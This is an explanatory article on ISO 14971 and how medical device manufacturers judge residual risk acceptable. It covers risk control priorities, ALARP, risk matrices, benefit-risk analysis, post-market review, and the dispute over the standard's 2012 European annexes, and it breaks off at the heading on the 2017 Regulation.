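# Residual risk acceptability in ISO 14971, the medical device risk management standard

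## What is ISO 14971, and what does it mean by residual risk?

ISO 14971 is the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. It describes a process in which a manufacturer works out how its device could hurt someone, estimates how likely and how serious each harm is, reduces the risks, and decides whether the remaining risk, called residual risk, is acceptable. Some risk always remains. A scalpel, for example, has to be sharp, and an X-ray machine has to emit radiation.

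ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, is a federation of national standards bodies. It writes the standard jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which sets standards for electrical technology. The current edition, ISO's *Medical devices* (2019), applies to physical devices, laboratory tests and software, and to every phase of a product's life from first concept to disposal. It covers risks related to data security, electricity, moving parts and radiation, among others. It does not cover business risk or the decision to use a device in a particular clinical procedure, which can depend on a doctor's knowledge of the patient or on the patient's own opinion. Manufacturers are the main users, but suppliers can also use it, as can makers of products that count as medical devices in only some countries, such as disinfectants.

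### Why a voluntary standard carries legal weight

ISO 14971 is voluntary in itself, and its legal significance comes from how regulators use it. The clearest example is the European Union, where the law sets general safety requirements for devices and leaves much of the technical detail to harmonised standards. These are European standards that the European Commission has requested and then listed in the EU's Official Journal. A manufacturer that follows one gains a *presumption of conformity*, which means the authorities presume that its device meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

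The presumption applies only where the standard and the law agree. The European edition, EN ISO 14971, therefore includes additional annexes, called the Annexes Z, that show how far the standard covers each legal requirement. The 2012 version of these annexes started a long dispute. According to course notes from RCET, an Indian college, a 2021 amendment added the annexes for the current EU device regulations.

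Manufacturers can choose whether to use ISO 14971, according to the *Consensus Paper for the Interpretation and Application of Annexes Z* (2014) from the Notified Bodies Recommendation Group. Notified bodies are the organisations that EU states designate to assess devices against the law. A manufacturer that does not use the standard has to show by other means that it meets the legal requirements.

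The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recognised the 2019 edition within weeks of its publication (Mezher, *FDA Recognizes New Version of ISO 14971*, 2020). In 2026 it still expected evidence on biological risk to be consistent with that edition, according to *The FDA's Recognition of ISO 10993-1:2025* by the consultancy NAMSA.

### The editions

The standard grew out of European law. In the early 1990s EU directives made risk analysis a legal duty for device makers, and in 1994 a European standard, EN 1441, gave them a procedure for it. EN 1441 covered identifying hazards and estimating risks, but gave manufacturers little help with what to do next. Jos van Vroonhoven of Philips, convener of the joint ISO and IEC working group, describes in *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971* how the group converted EN 1441 with minimal editing into ISO 14971-1 in 1998, meaning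 it to be the first part of a series. The group then decided that one document should cover the whole process, which led to the first edition of ISO 14971 in 2000. A second edition followed in 2007 and a third on 10 December 2019.

A guidance document, ISO/TR 24971, accompanies the standard. ISO issued the first version, the 12-page *Medical devices* (2013), because manufacturers were having difficulty putting some clauses into practice. The 2020 version is far longer and includes several annexes that used to be in the standard itself. The Bureau of Indian Standards has adopted it word for word as *Medical Devices* (2023).

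The 2019 edition is still current. ISO confirmed it on 7 March 2025 and still listed it as confirmed in June 2026. Only the guidance is changing. A ballot on a successor to the 2020 version opened on 31 March 2026, and ISO still ties the successor's scope to the 2019 standard. The *Medical devices* entry from DIN, the German standards body, dates the start of the project to 6 July 2026. A separate guidance document on machine learning came out in June 2026. It adds no requirements to the standard, according to NSF's *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026).

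### From hazard to residual risk

An infusion pump, which feeds a drug into a patient at a controlled rate, can illustrate the standard's vocabulary. Suppose the pump delivers an opioid painkiller and can deliver too much.

A *hazard* is a potential source of harm. Here it is the opioid, which can stop a person's breathing if the dose is too large. The drug hurts no one while it sits in its reservoir, so some event has to occur before it causes harm. The FDA's 2014 guidance on infusion pumps lists several events that could release an overdose: a user strikes a key twice and programs the wrong setting, a valve in the line breaks, or someone places the pump much higher than the patient and the drug runs down under gravity.

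Any of these can produce a *hazardous situation*, a circumstance that exposes people, property or the environment to a hazard: the patient is now connected to a pump that is running too fast. *Harm* is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. For this patient it could be anything from drowsiness to death, or nothing at all if a nurse notices in time. (The FDA's own tables use "hazard" more loosely. They count "incorrect dose value entered" as a hazard, where in ISO's terms it is one event in the sequence that leads to a hazardous situation.)

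*Risk* is the combination of the probability that harm occurs and the severity of that harm. The probability covers the whole chain of events, and manufacturers often split it in two:

P = P1 × P2

P1 is the probability that the hazardous situation arises, and P2 is the probability that it then leads to harm. The guidance in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition gives the example of a device with a live wire under its cover. The insulation cracks (probability 0.01) and falls off (0.10), the user connects the device and turns it on (0.10), and the user removes the cover (0.10). If these events are independent, P1 is the product of the four probabilities, or 1 in 100,000. For the exposed user, P2 is 0.10 for a shock that causes discomfort, 0.01 for a burn and 0.001 for death. Multiplying P1 by P2 gives 1 in a million for discomfort, 1 in 10 million for a burn and 1 in 100 million for death.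 The manufacturer has to consider all three risks from this hazardous situation, since a lesser harm that happens more often can be the larger risk. It also has to specify whether the probability is per use, per device, per hour of use, or within a population.

Manufacturers often have no figures for these probabilities. If a manufacturer can estimate only one of the two, it can set the other to 1, which errs on the side of caution. Software failures are harder to estimate, because a programming error causes a failure only when certain inputs occur together, and engineers have no agreed method for estimating how often that will happen. Where probability cannot be estimated at all, under the guidance, manufacturers should judge the risk on severity alone. This matters for pumps because software error messages are among the problems that users most often report to the FDA.

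*Residual risk* is the risk that remains after the manufacturer has implemented its risk control measures. For the pump, it is the chance of a harmful overdose despite the dose limits, alarms and training. The term also includes risks that needed no control measures. Van Vroonhoven explains that if an estimated risk is acceptable at the first evaluation, it becomes the residual risk. *Overall residual risk* means all of a device's residual risks judged together. The standard defines *safety* as "freedom from unacceptable risk", so a pump can be safe in this sense even if it could kill someone, as long as that risk is acceptable.

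### The process in order

The manufacturer first writes a *risk management plan*, which assigns responsibilities and records the risk acceptability criteria, the tests that a risk must pass to count as acceptable. The criteria have to come before the assessment, because a team that already knows its results could be tempted to choose criteria that those results meet. The manufacturer records everything that follows in a risk management file, where a reader can trace each hazard from its discovery to the judgement on the remaining risk.

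*Risk analysis* comes next. The manufacturer describes the device's intended use and its reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is unintended use that can be predicted from ordinary human behaviour, such as a hospital reusing a single-use product. The manufacturer then identifies the characteristics that affect safety, the hazards, and the sequences of events that lead to hazardous situations, and estimates the risk in each situation. In *risk evaluation*, it compares these estimates with the criteria in the plan. Any risk that does not meet them goes on to *risk control*.

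There are three kinds of risk control, in a fixed order of priority:

1. *Safe design*: design and manufacture the device so that the hazard is absent, or so that the harm is less likely or less severe.
2. *Protective measures*: add guards, cut-off valves or alarms, in the device or in its manufacture.
3. *Information for safety*: give users warnings, instructions and training.

The guidance justifies the order by how effective each kind generally is, and illustrates it with real devices:

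| Hazardous situation | Safe design | Protective measure | Information for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software failure in a ventilator puts excessive pressure in the patient's airway | Blower that cannot deliver high pressure | Over-pressure valve | Instruction to use only the manufacturer's breathing hose |
| Pacemaker stops because its battery runs down early | Reliable long-life battery | Alarm before the battery is empty | Information on typical battery life |
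| Someone reuses a syringe on a second patient | Syringe that destroys itself after use | Clear sign that it has had its first use | Warning against reuse |
| Stray radiation from X-ray equipment reaches staff | Not feasible | Lead shields and aprons | Information on radiation levels in each zone |

For the opioid pump, safe design might mean a motor that cannot run fast enough to deliver a fatal dose, though that may not be feasible if the same pump has to deliver other drugs quickly. A protective measure would be software that checks each programmed dose against a limit, and information for safety would be a warning label. The FDA guidance helps explain why the order matters. Users work around dose limits that do not suit the treatment, they ignore warnings that appear too often, and background noise drowns out alarms. A motor that cannot run faster works without anyone's attention. Annex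 I of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017) requires the same order of priority.

The manufacturer must verify that each control measure is in place and that it works. The next step is *evaluation of residual risk*, which uses the same criteria as before. If the risk still does not meet them, the manufacturer adds further controls. If further control is not practicable, the manufacturer may carry out a benefit-risk analysis, which weighs the benefits of the device's intended use against the residual risk. If the benefits do not outweigh the risk, the manufacturer must change the device, restrict its use (by excluding vulnerable patients, for example) or abandon it. The manufacturer also checks whether the controls have introduced new risks. For example, a software change that fixes one risk can disable a safeguard elsewhere.

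After accepting each individual risk, the manufacturer evaluates the *overall residual risk*, because many small risks can add up to a large one. It judges the remaining risks together, in relation to the device's benefits. If the result is acceptable, the manufacturer must tell users about any significant residual risks. This disclosure differs from information for safety, such as the instruction "Do not reuse", which counts as a risk control. For example, disclosing that radiation therapy can redden the skin does not reduce that risk, but it helps doctor and patient decide whether to go ahead.

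A *review* before the product goes on sale checks that the manufacturer has carried out the plan and that the overall residual risk is acceptable. *Monitoring after sale* continues for as long as the device is in use. The manufacturer must seek information from users, its supply chain and public reports on similar products, rather than just wait for complaints. This monitoring can reveal unforeseen hazards, which earlier estimates of residual risk did not include. A known risk can also become unacceptable even if the device has not changed. Van Vroonhoven points out that new technology with smaller risks may become available, and the manufacturer must then ask whether its own device still has a favourable balance of benefit and risk.

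### No set level of acceptable risk

Every step after the plan depends on the acceptability criteria, which the standard does not supply. It requires each manufacturer to set its own "objective criteria" and gives no maximum tolerable probability of death for an infusion pump or any other device. The reason given is that patients, doctors, companies and governments can each weigh a risk differently against the expected benefit. Their views vary with culture, the patient's state of health, and whether the exposure seems involuntary or the cause poorly understood.

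In van Vroonhoven's account, the later evaluation is objective because the criteria are already in the plan. This guards against changing the criteria afterwards, but it does not show that they were right to begin with. Since safety means freedom from unacceptable risk, the criteria also determine which devices count as safe. Two companies could build the same opioid pump, set different limits on the chance of a fatal overdose, and both follow the process correctly, with one selling its pump as safe and the other sending it back for redesign. Manufacturers must take regulations, product standards and the state of the art into account when they set their criteria, which limits such differences but leaves the final choice to each manufacturer.

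## How does a manufacturer decide that the remaining risk is acceptable?

A company's top management first writes a policy on how staff should set risk acceptability criteria. The staff then use the policy to set criteria for a particular device and record them in the device's risk management plan. In a large corporation, as van Vroonhoven notes, "top management" can mean the people who run one division, so two divisions of the same company can have different policies.

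### From policy to criteria

Under clause 4.2 of the 2019 edition, management must make sure that the criteria for acceptable risk are based on relevant international standards and the regulations of the countries where the device will be sold. It must also consider the generally acknowledged state of the art and the known concerns of stakeholders, such as patients and doctors. *State of the art* means what people in technology and medicine currently accept as good practice, which may not be the most advanced solution. In *ISO TR 24971:2020*, Edwin Bills (2020), a consultant who has sat on the standard's working group for more than 20 years, suggests that manufacturers use focus groups and experts in the use of the product to learn about stakeholders' concerns. People often perceive a risk as larger or smaller than the data indicate, and in the 2007 edition ISO advised manufacturers that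 they might have to give some risks extra weight to meet public expectations.

For many risks, the criterion for acceptability comes from a product safety standard written by a committee of experts. IEC 60601-1, the general standard for electrical medical equipment, limits leakage current, the stray current that can pass through someone touching a device. ISO explained in 2013 guidance that a manufacturer who meets this limit in the specified test can presume that the residual risk is acceptable, and need not estimate or evaluate it. The presumption no longer holds if there is objective evidence against it, such as accident reports, recalls or complaints. Where no standard covers a risk, the manufacturer can compare it with the risks of devices already in use, or look at data from clinical studies.

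According to Bills, many companies misunderstood the policy requirement and drew a chart instead, because ISO had explained it so little. Annex C of ISO/TR 24971:2020 now gives it five pages. A policy can have five parts: its purpose, its scope, the factors that determine the criteria, the approach to risk control, and the rules for review and approval. The approach to risk control is management's decision on how far to keep reducing a risk. The main options are:

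- *As low as reasonably practicable* (ALARP): reduce the risk until further reduction is impracticable, with cost allowed to count.
- *As low as reasonably achievable* (ALARA): reduce it until further reduction is technically unachievable, whatever the cost. This approach is common in radiation protection.
- *As far as possible*, without worsening the balance of benefit and risk: this is the approach in EU law, which ISO's European edition of 2012 interpreted as excluding cost as a reason to stop.

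Each approach to reducing risk needs a stopping point. Bills argues that a company can always add another control that brings a tiny improvement, so it can hardly prove to an auditor that it has reduced a risk as far as possible. Van Vroonhoven proposes that manufacturers define the stopping points in their risk acceptability policy. They can take these from standards that give specific technical solutions, from limits in local regulations or, where neither exists, from a chart of probability and severity.

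### ALARP and the three-region chart

The 2007 edition described ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable) in detail. After a manufacturer applies a control, the residual risk may exceed the company's limit, be negligible (comparable with the everyday risks that people tolerate), or lie in between. The manufacturer can accept a risk that lies in between after choosing the option that reduces it to the lowest practicable level, considering the benefits and the cost of reducing it further.

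ISO illustrated this with a chart. It had five levels of severity, from "negligible" (inconvenience or temporary discomfort) to "catastrophic" (death), and five levels of probability:

| Level | Probability of harm |
|---|---|
| Frequent | 1 in 1,000 or more |
| Probable | From 1 in 10,000 up to 1 in 1,000 |
| Occasional | From 1 in 100,000 up to 1 in 10,000 |
| Remote | From 1 in 1 million up to 1 in 100,000 |
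| Improbable | Less than 1 in 1 million |

Each combination of severity and probability fell into one of three regions: unacceptable risk, "investigate further risk reduction", or insignificant risk. The levels and regions were examples, and each company could define its own.

Many companies labelled the middle region "ALARP". Bills considers this a mistake, because ALARP is an approach to deciding how far to reduce a risk and does not belong on a chart. BSI's *ISO 14971:2019 Risk Management for Medical Devices* (2019), a set of answers from the British standards body, likewise describes ALARP as a risk management policy. A team that sees "ALARP" on the chart may accept a risk because of where it falls, when its position only means that the team should look for further controls.

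The 2007 edition divided practicability into two parts. *Technical practicability* is the ability to reduce a risk regardless of cost. One of the edition's examples is an electrosurgical unit, which cuts tissue with high-frequency current. A manufacturer could reduce its power below the effective level, but the unit would no longer work. Adding alarms can also be technically impracticable if there are so many that they confuse the user.

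*Economic practicability* is the ability to reduce a risk without making the device "an unsound economic proposition". ISO's example of a measure that would make a device uneconomic was duplicating every critical component in a defibrillator. Manufacturers could consider cost only to the extent that price and availability affect people's health, and could not use it to justify unnecessary risk. They should normally reduce a risk just below the company's limit even at considerable cost, while a risk close to insignificant might need reducing further only if this was easy. ISO gave no figures for any of this. In 2019, van Vroonhoven paraphrased ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable) as "technically feasible in practice", without mentioning cost, so even people close to the standard do not always use the term in the same way.

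### Judging each risk

Clause 7.3 of the 2019 edition covers the first judgement, on each residual risk separately. An invented infusion pump can show the arithmetic. Its manufacturer has set a limit of 1 in a million per infusion for serious harm from any single risk. If someone places the pump too high, the drug runs down under gravity. This leads to an overdose situation in 1 of 10,000 infusions, and 1 in 10 of these causes serious harm:

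P = 1/10,000 × 1/10 = 1/100,000

Suppose a drug-delivery device has an overdose risk of 1 in 100,000, ten times the manufacturer's limit of 1 in 1 million. The manufacturer adds a valve that closes when the drug flows too fast and stops 19 of every 20 overdoses. The risk falls to 1 in 2 million, which is half the limit, so the manufacturer can accept it.

If the valve had been part of the design from the start, the manufacturer would only have needed to estimate the risk with the valve in place. Van Vroonhoven discourages companies from estimating what the risk would be without a control that the device will always have.

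### Weighing a risk against benefits

If no practicable control had brought the hypothetical pump's risk below 1 in 100,000, the manufacturer could have gathered data and literature to support a benefit-risk analysis under clause 7.4. A column in Outsourced Pharma (2021) points out that this clause applies only to individual risks that fail the criteria. The standard therefore doesn't require the analysis for a risk that passes, though regulators may require more.

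The 2007 edition referred to "medical benefits" without defining them. In 2019 ISO defined a *benefit* as a positive impact or desirable outcome for a person's health from using the device, or a positive impact on patient management or public health. Benefits can include a better quality of life or a more useful diagnosis, but not a manufacturer's profits.

Under the 2007 guidance, a manufacturer estimated a device's benefit from its expected performance in clinical use, the expected outcome of that performance, and how other treatments compare. The best evidence is clinical data showing that the device works consistently. Early in the design there may be no such data, so the manufacturer has to predict the benefit from laboratory performance and quality checks. If the risks are significant and the benefit is very uncertain, the manufacturer should test the benefit as soon as possible, in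 a clinical investigation or a substitute study, so that patients are not exposed to a large risk without benefiting. In *Risk benefit analysis and residual risk are key components of ISO 14971:2019*, a blog post from the company Criterion Edge, van Vroonhoven also calls for objective evidence in addition to theoretical risks and benefits.

Comparing risks with benefits is harder because a direct comparison needs a common scale, and ISO acknowledged that there was no standardised way to estimate benefit. One example it gave was whether pain or loss of mobility is worse. The decision was "essentially a matter of judgment" by experienced and knowledgeable people, who should consider whether another design or treatment could give the same benefit with less risk.

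ISO's examples show how much the evidence can vary:

- *High-frequency surgery*: patients can suffer burns if staff attach the return electrode badly. Devices that meet the product standard still cause some burns, but ISO judged that the benefit over other surgical techniques outweighs this risk.
- *X-rays*: if a manufacturer wants to use radiation for a new kind of imaging that no standard covers, it should verify that the balance of risk and benefit is at least as good as that of the alternatives.
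- *Cochlear implants*: these restore some hearing and have to work for decades, and nobody can practicably test a component for that long before sale. The manufacturer has to weigh the hope of better hearing against a failure rate that it can only partly verify. ISO expected the answer to differ from case to case.

### Judging all the risks together

Assume that the invented pump has twenty residual risks, each with a 1 in 2 million chance of serious harm per infusion. Each one passes. Together they come to:

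20 × 1/2,000,000 = 1/100,000

This total is ten times the limit for a single risk, and it is the same figure that led the manufacturer to add the valve. In a million infusions, about ten patients would suffer serious harm. The total does not automatically make the pump unacceptable, because the limit applied to single risks. The manufacturer needs another way to judge the total, and the standard's requirements for this changed considerably in 2019.

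| Judgement | 2007 edition | 2019 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Each residual risk | Compare it with the criteria in the plan (6.4) | Same (7.3) |
| A risk that fails, where further control is not practicable | The manufacturer may weigh it against "medical benefits" (6.5) | The manufacturer may weigh it against benefits, now defined (7.4) |
| Overall residual risk | Compare it with the criteria in the plan; if it fails, the manufacturer may weigh it against medical benefits (7) | Evaluate it in relation to benefits in every case, using a method and criteria stated in the plan (8) |
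| Disclosure to users | Separate requirements for accepted risks, risks outweighed by benefits, and overall risk (6.4, 6.5, 7) | One requirement, after accepting the overall risk (8) |

Under the 2007 edition, a manufacturer whose plan contained only the limit for single risks might have judged the pump unacceptable at the first step and then considered its benefits. With a looser limit for the total risk, the pump would have passed without anyone having to consider its benefits. Van Vroonhoven writes that it was unclear which criteria applied, whether benefits could count in the first step, and which individual risks to include. Since 2019, a single evaluation has included the contributions of all residual risks. The criteria for the total can differ from those for individual risks, but the manufacturer has to state them and its evaluation method in the plan.

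The change from 2000 to 2007 was smaller. Bills traces the duty to have a policy to clause 3.3(a) of the 2000 edition. That edition's definition of risk evaluation also referred to the "current values of society". The working group removed this phrase in 2007 because it considered the wording imprecise, and added requirements for the policy and guidance on acceptability to compensate. ISO described the 2007 changes to the requirements as minor and named none that concerned the overall evaluation.

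ISO has no preferred method for judging the overall risk. The techniques it suggested in 2007 include:

- *Fault tree analysis*: work backwards from a harm to the combinations of faults that could cause it, and calculate their combined probability.
- *A check for conflicts*: one warning might tell staff never to leave an unconscious patient unattended, while another tells them to stay away from the patient during an X-ray.
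- *Comparison with similar devices*, using up-to-date information on accidents.
- *A fresh review* by specialists who know how such devices are used but did not help develop this one.

Van Vroonhoven adds that one control may reduce two independent risks. If the hypothetical pump's valve also protects against a software error, a stuck valve exposes the patient to both risks.

Looking at the total also makes the criteria harder to game. The 2007 edition let manufacturers decide what counts as one hazardous situation. A company could divide the pump's original overdose risk among twenty causes, each at 1 in 2 million, and pass every one without adding a valve. A fault tree for overdoses would combine the twenty causes into one total.

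The manufacturer discloses the significant residual risks in the documents that come with the device. Van Vroonhoven's examples include blood in the urine after a machine breaks up kidney stones, and a swollen eye after eye surgery. In 2007 ISO let the manufacturer decide what to disclose and in how much detail.

### When the probability is unknown

The pump calculation depends on knowing how often the overdose occurs. For software errors, that frequency is usually unknown. ISO's other examples of cases where the frequency is unknown include sabotage, some toxic substances with no known safe dose, and new hazards that scientists poorly understand, such as the agent that causes mad cow disease.

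If the possible harm is trivial, the manufacturer can accept the risk without an estimate. For severe harm, the 2007 guidance recommended a reasonable worst-case probability, in some cases 1. Applied to the invented pump, this gives an awkward result. Say that a software error could make the pump run too fast, and that the manufacturer assumes it will happen in every infusion. With the same 1 in 10 chance of harm and the same valve, the risk is:

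1 × 1/10 × 1/20 = 1/200

This is 5,000 times the limit. The valve would pass only if it failed in no more than 1 of 100,000 overdoses. The worst-case assumption makes the numerical limit almost useless here, so the manufacturer needs another criterion.

The risk management plan must include criteria for accepting risks whose probability cannot be estimated, and these criteria can rest on severity alone. For software, ISO's 2020 guidance advises manufacturers to focus on preventing faults rather than estimating their probability. The standard's 2007 edition recommended more rigorous development where a fault could do more harm and where safeguards outside the software offered less protection. This relies on the usual assumption, as ISO described it, that careful development leaves fewer errors. The manufacturer then accepts the risk because of how it developed the software, without knowing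 how large the risk is.

### The weaknesses of risk matrices

A *risk matrix*, like the chart in the 2007 edition, sorts risks into cells by probability and severity. The standard has never required one, and van Vroonhoven stresses that a matrix alone cannot serve as the acceptability criteria, which must also reflect regulations and standards.

Sorting risks into levels discards information. The probability scale in the 2007 chart puts risks of 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 11,000 in the same row, although the second is about nine times larger, and puts risks of 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 101,000 in different rows, although they are almost the same. ISO warned that three levels may be too few for good decisions, while more than five can require much more data. A matrix also doesn't show how small risks add up. Each of the pump's twenty risks is "improbable", but their total is on the border between "remote"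 and "occasional".

Manufacturers seldom put numbers on severity, because it is hard to compare a death with a permanent disability. Some nevertheless calculate a *risk priority number*, which multiplies ratings for severity, frequency and how hard a fault is to detect. Bills points out that the car industry dropped this method because it led to wrong choices, and that it matches none of the recognised approaches to acceptability for medical devices. He also criticises companies that use one chart for all their products, since acceptable risk should differ between kinds of device. His objections come from long professional experience, and he gives no data on whether devices approved with a matrix harm more patients.

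### Reopening the decision after sale

Even a careful estimate can prove wrong once patients use the device. The pump's manufacturer would need to observe about 3 million infusions without serious harm to be 95% confident that the true risk was below its limit of 1 in a million, which it could hardly do before sale. Its estimate of 1 in 2 million therefore has to come from tests of parts, experience with similar pumps and expert judgement.

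Suppose that after 4 million infusions, hospitals have reported 12 cases of serious harm from gravity overdoses, where the manufacturer expected two. The observed rate is 3 in a million, three times the limit, so the earlier acceptance no longer holds. The manufacturer has to reassess the risk, consider further controls, and possibly take action on pumps already in hospitals.

The 2007 edition required a review if someone found a new hazard or hazardous situation, or if an estimated risk was no longer acceptable. The 2019 edition also requires the manufacturer to check whether the benefits still outweigh the overall residual risk and whether the state of the art has changed. A pump could therefore come up for review if it relieves less pain than the manufacturer predicted, even when it harms no more patients than expected.

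The amount of monitoring needed depends on the device. The 2020 guidance suggests that limited monitoring may be enough for a device with a long history and well-understood risks, while a novel treatment may need clinical follow-up studies. It also recommends statistical methods, because trends can be hard to spot in a large number of reports from many sources.

The criteria can also change. Top management must review the risk management process at planned intervals, and the guidance suggests checking whether the criteria are still adequate. This could lead to a stricter limit, but a company whose pump had just failed could also be tempted to loosen it. The company would have to record the change in the risk management file and base the new limit on its policy, which top management also writes.

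## Why did the 2012 European edition say the standard fell short of EU law?

Under ISO 14971, a manufacturer writes its own policy, sets its own limits and judges whether its device meets them. The European Commission came to doubt that EU law allowed this much freedom. In October 2010, according to the Notified Bodies Recommendation Group, a regular review confirmed the 2007 edition by a broad majority. The next month, the Commission formally objected to several harmonised standards, including the European edition of ISO 14971, and then compared them with the law in detail.

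The main law at the time was the Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 93/42/EEC of 14 June 1993 concerning medical devices* (1993). Annex I of the directive listed the essential requirements for every device, and Article 5 let the Commission or a member state object to a harmonised standard that did not fully meet them. The dispute turned on three sections of Annex I:

- *Section 1*: any risks must be acceptable "when weighed against the benefits to the patient" and compatible with a high level of protection.
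- *Section 2*: the manufacturer must first "eliminate or reduce risks as far as possible", then take protective measures "where appropriate" against risks it cannot eliminate, and finally inform users of the residual risks.
- *Section 6*: any undesirable side effect must be an acceptable risk when weighed against the device's intended performance.

### An unchanged standard with new annexes

Johner Institut's *ISO 14971:2012 (Anhang ZA)*, a commentary by a German consultancy, lists three possible responses to the objection: withdraw the standard's harmonised status, change its text, or reinterpret it. Withdrawal was apparently discussed briefly. In the end, the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) adopted the 2007 text "without any modification" and added new annexes: ZA for medical devices in general, ZB for active implants such as pacemakers, and ZC for laboratory tests. The new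 edition, EN ISO 14971:2012, became the harmonised version on 1 September 2012, with no transition period. Outside Europe, manufacturers could keep using the 2007 edition.

According to Annex ZA of EN ISO 14971:2012, the authorities still "strongly recommend" the standard, because in their experience it leads to better compliance. But a manufacturer that followed only the standard would not entirely meet any of the essential requirements. The annex lists seven content deviations, points on which the standard departs from the directive or might seem to:

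| Subject | What the standard allows | What the directive requires, in the Commission's reading | What follows for the manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible risks | The manufacturer may disregard them | Reduce every risk as much as possible, and weigh all risks against the benefit | Take all risks into account |
| 2. Acceptability limits | The manufacturer sets them, and only risks that fail need enter the overall benefit-risk analysis | Reduce and weigh all risks, whatever the limit | Apply no limit before doing so |
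| 3. Extent of reduction | ALARP, which lets cost count | Reduction "as far as possible", with no room for cost | Do not use cost as a reason to stop |
| 4. Benefit-risk analysis | Optional, for risks that fail the criteria | An overall analysis in every case | Analyse each risk and the total in all cases |
| 5. Choice of controls | Use one or more of the three kinds, and stop once the risk is acceptable | Apply the three kinds cumulatively | Use all three, unless a further control adds no safety |
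| 6. Safe design | "Inherent safety by design", without a definition | Eliminate or reduce risks as far as possible through safe design and construction | Follow the directive's more precise wording |
| 7. Information for users | Information for safety counts as a risk control | Inform users of the residual risks | Claim no risk reduction from information |

Manufacturers, notified bodies and national authorities interpreted these points differently. The notified bodies' consensus paper of October 2014 was an attempt to agree on a practical reading. Of the 18 members of its working group, six came from notified bodies and twelve, including van Vroonhoven, came from manufacturers or their trade associations. The Commission did not accept the paper, so it never had official status, but manufacturers learned from it what the assessors would look for.

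### Small risks and the manufacturer's own limits

The Commission's position on negligible risks had good support in the text. Section 1 covers "any risks", and neither Section 1 nor Section 2 makes an exception for small ones. Johner Institut concluded that the usual traffic-light chart no longer had a green region, because no risk was now small enough to ignore.

The Notified Bodies Recommendation Group replied that manufacturers should identify every known and foreseeable hazard, estimate the risk in each hazardous situation and record the results, which would give all risks enough attention. This does not answer the objection, because a manufacturer can record a small risk without reducing it. The group also assumed that "risk" in the directives means what ISO calls "unacceptable risk", so that acceptable risks would need no reduction. But under that interpretation, Section 1 would require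 unacceptable risks to be acceptable.

On the second deviation, the Commission concluded that a manufacturer "may not apply any criteria of risk acceptability" before it had applied Sections 1 and 2. A reader of Johner Institut's commentary took this to mean that companies could still rate their risks for an overview, but could draw no consequences from the ratings. Christian Johner answered that a manufacturer has to accept some risks once it has reduced them, because otherwise no product would reach the market.

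The notified bodies offered a way to decide when to stop. If death or a serious deterioration in health is unlikely, the manufacturer should consider the risk acceptable. Otherwise it must reduce the risk, and can choose an end-point such as:

1. the controls in a harmonised standard for that kind of device;
2. if there is none, another recognised standard or publication;
3. if there is none of these either, the manufacturer's own criteria, based on past data, best medical practice and the state of the art;
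4. the point at which further controls no longer improve safety.

The directive partly supports these end-points, since Section 2 requires manufacturers to take account of the "generally acknowledged state of the art". The opening test is weaker because the group took it from the rules on when to act on devices already on sale, and a device that often causes minor burns would pass it even if a simple change could prevent the burns.

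The directive requires risks to be acceptable but gives no numerical limits, so somebody has to set them. The text therefore doesn't support a ban on acceptability criteria, but it does support the Commission's narrower point that a manufacturer cannot use a limit to avoid reducing a risk or weighing it against the benefits.

### Whether cost can count

The Commission held that the directive's phrase "as far as possible" left no room for economic considerations, and that neither manufacturers nor notified bodies could consider cost when applying ALARP.

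The notified bodies responded by citing one of the directive's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain a law's purpose. In this recital, which had been in the directive since 1993, the Council of the European Communities required that any reference to minimising or reducing risk take account of "technical and economical considerations compatible with a high level of protection". Another recital calls for the essential requirements to be "applied with discretion" for similar reasons. The *IVD Directive* (1998), which covers laboratory tests, has a comparable recital.

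A recital cannot override a law's binding provisions, but it can help interpret an unclear one. "As far as possible" is unclear about cost, and the words that rule cost out come from the 2012 annexes, not the directive's requirements. On this point, the legal text supports the notified bodies' position. It still does not permit every use of ALARP, because manufacturers can consider cost only if the device offers a high level of protection.

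The notified bodies also worried that if risk reduction had no limit, many patients might no longer be able to afford the resulting devices. In their recommendation, they accepted that cost will always play a part in decisions, but said that a manufacturer must not trade safety for business interests and must document where it stops reducing risk and why. They did not explain how an assessor could tell a legitimate cost argument from such a trade-off.

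Johner Institut sided with the Commission and argued that economic considerations have no place in risk management. It asked what "practical" meant, and whether a company could stop reducing a risk when it lost interest, when it would have to redesign the device, or when it ran out of time and money. It advised companies to justify why they could not sensibly reduce each remaining risk further.

### Benefit-risk analysis in every case

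The Commission objected that risks are acceptable under Section 1 only when weighed against benefits, so manufacturers must always do this weighing. The notified bodies agreed that manufacturers must always weigh the total residual risk against the benefits, which ISO has also required since 2019.

The Commission wanted a risk-benefit analysis of each individual risk, while the notified bodies wanted one only for risks that fail the criteria and that the manufacturer cannot reduce further. The directive partly supports the Commission. Section 6 requires that any undesirable side effect be acceptable when weighed against the device's performance, which suggests a separate judgement on each. For other risks, such as an electrical fault, Section 1 could mean weighing them either one at a time or all together, so the Commission's conclusion went further than the provisions it relied on.

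### Controls and warnings

The fifth deviation would have obliged manufacturers to combine safe design, protective measures and safety information, even after one of them had made the risk acceptable. Johner could not see why an inherently safe design would need anything more. The notified bodies asked manufacturers to consider all appropriate controls but let them stop adding controls once the risk was acceptable.

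Section 2 falls between these positions. It calls for protective measures only "where appropriate" and only for risks that the manufacturer cannot eliminate. A manufacturer that has reduced a risk without eliminating it must therefore consider the next kind of control, but does not have to use all three kinds every time.

The sixth deviation mattered less. The notified bodies advised manufacturers to make both design and construction safe whenever possible, and did not think assessors needed to check anything further.

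The seventh deviation concerned warnings and instructions. Under the directive, the manufacturer's last step is to inform users of the residual risks. The Commission reasoned that these risks remain after all reduction, so telling users about them cannot reduce them further. It applied this reasoning to all information for users, including instructions.

The notified bodies relied on ISO's distinction between information for safety and disclosure of residual risk. An instruction such as "Do not hang this pump above the patient" can lower the probability of harm, so the manufacturer can count it as a risk control, but it cannot claim that disclosing a residual risk reduces that risk. Assessors would also ask for evidence that the information for safety works. Johner's example was software that asks a doctor whether he really wants to prescribe penicillin to an allergic patient.

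The notified bodies had the better reading on this point. Section 2's reference to residual risks "due to any shortcomings of the protection measures adopted" is about disclosing those risks. It doesn't imply that instructions have no effect.

### What the 2017 Regulation settled

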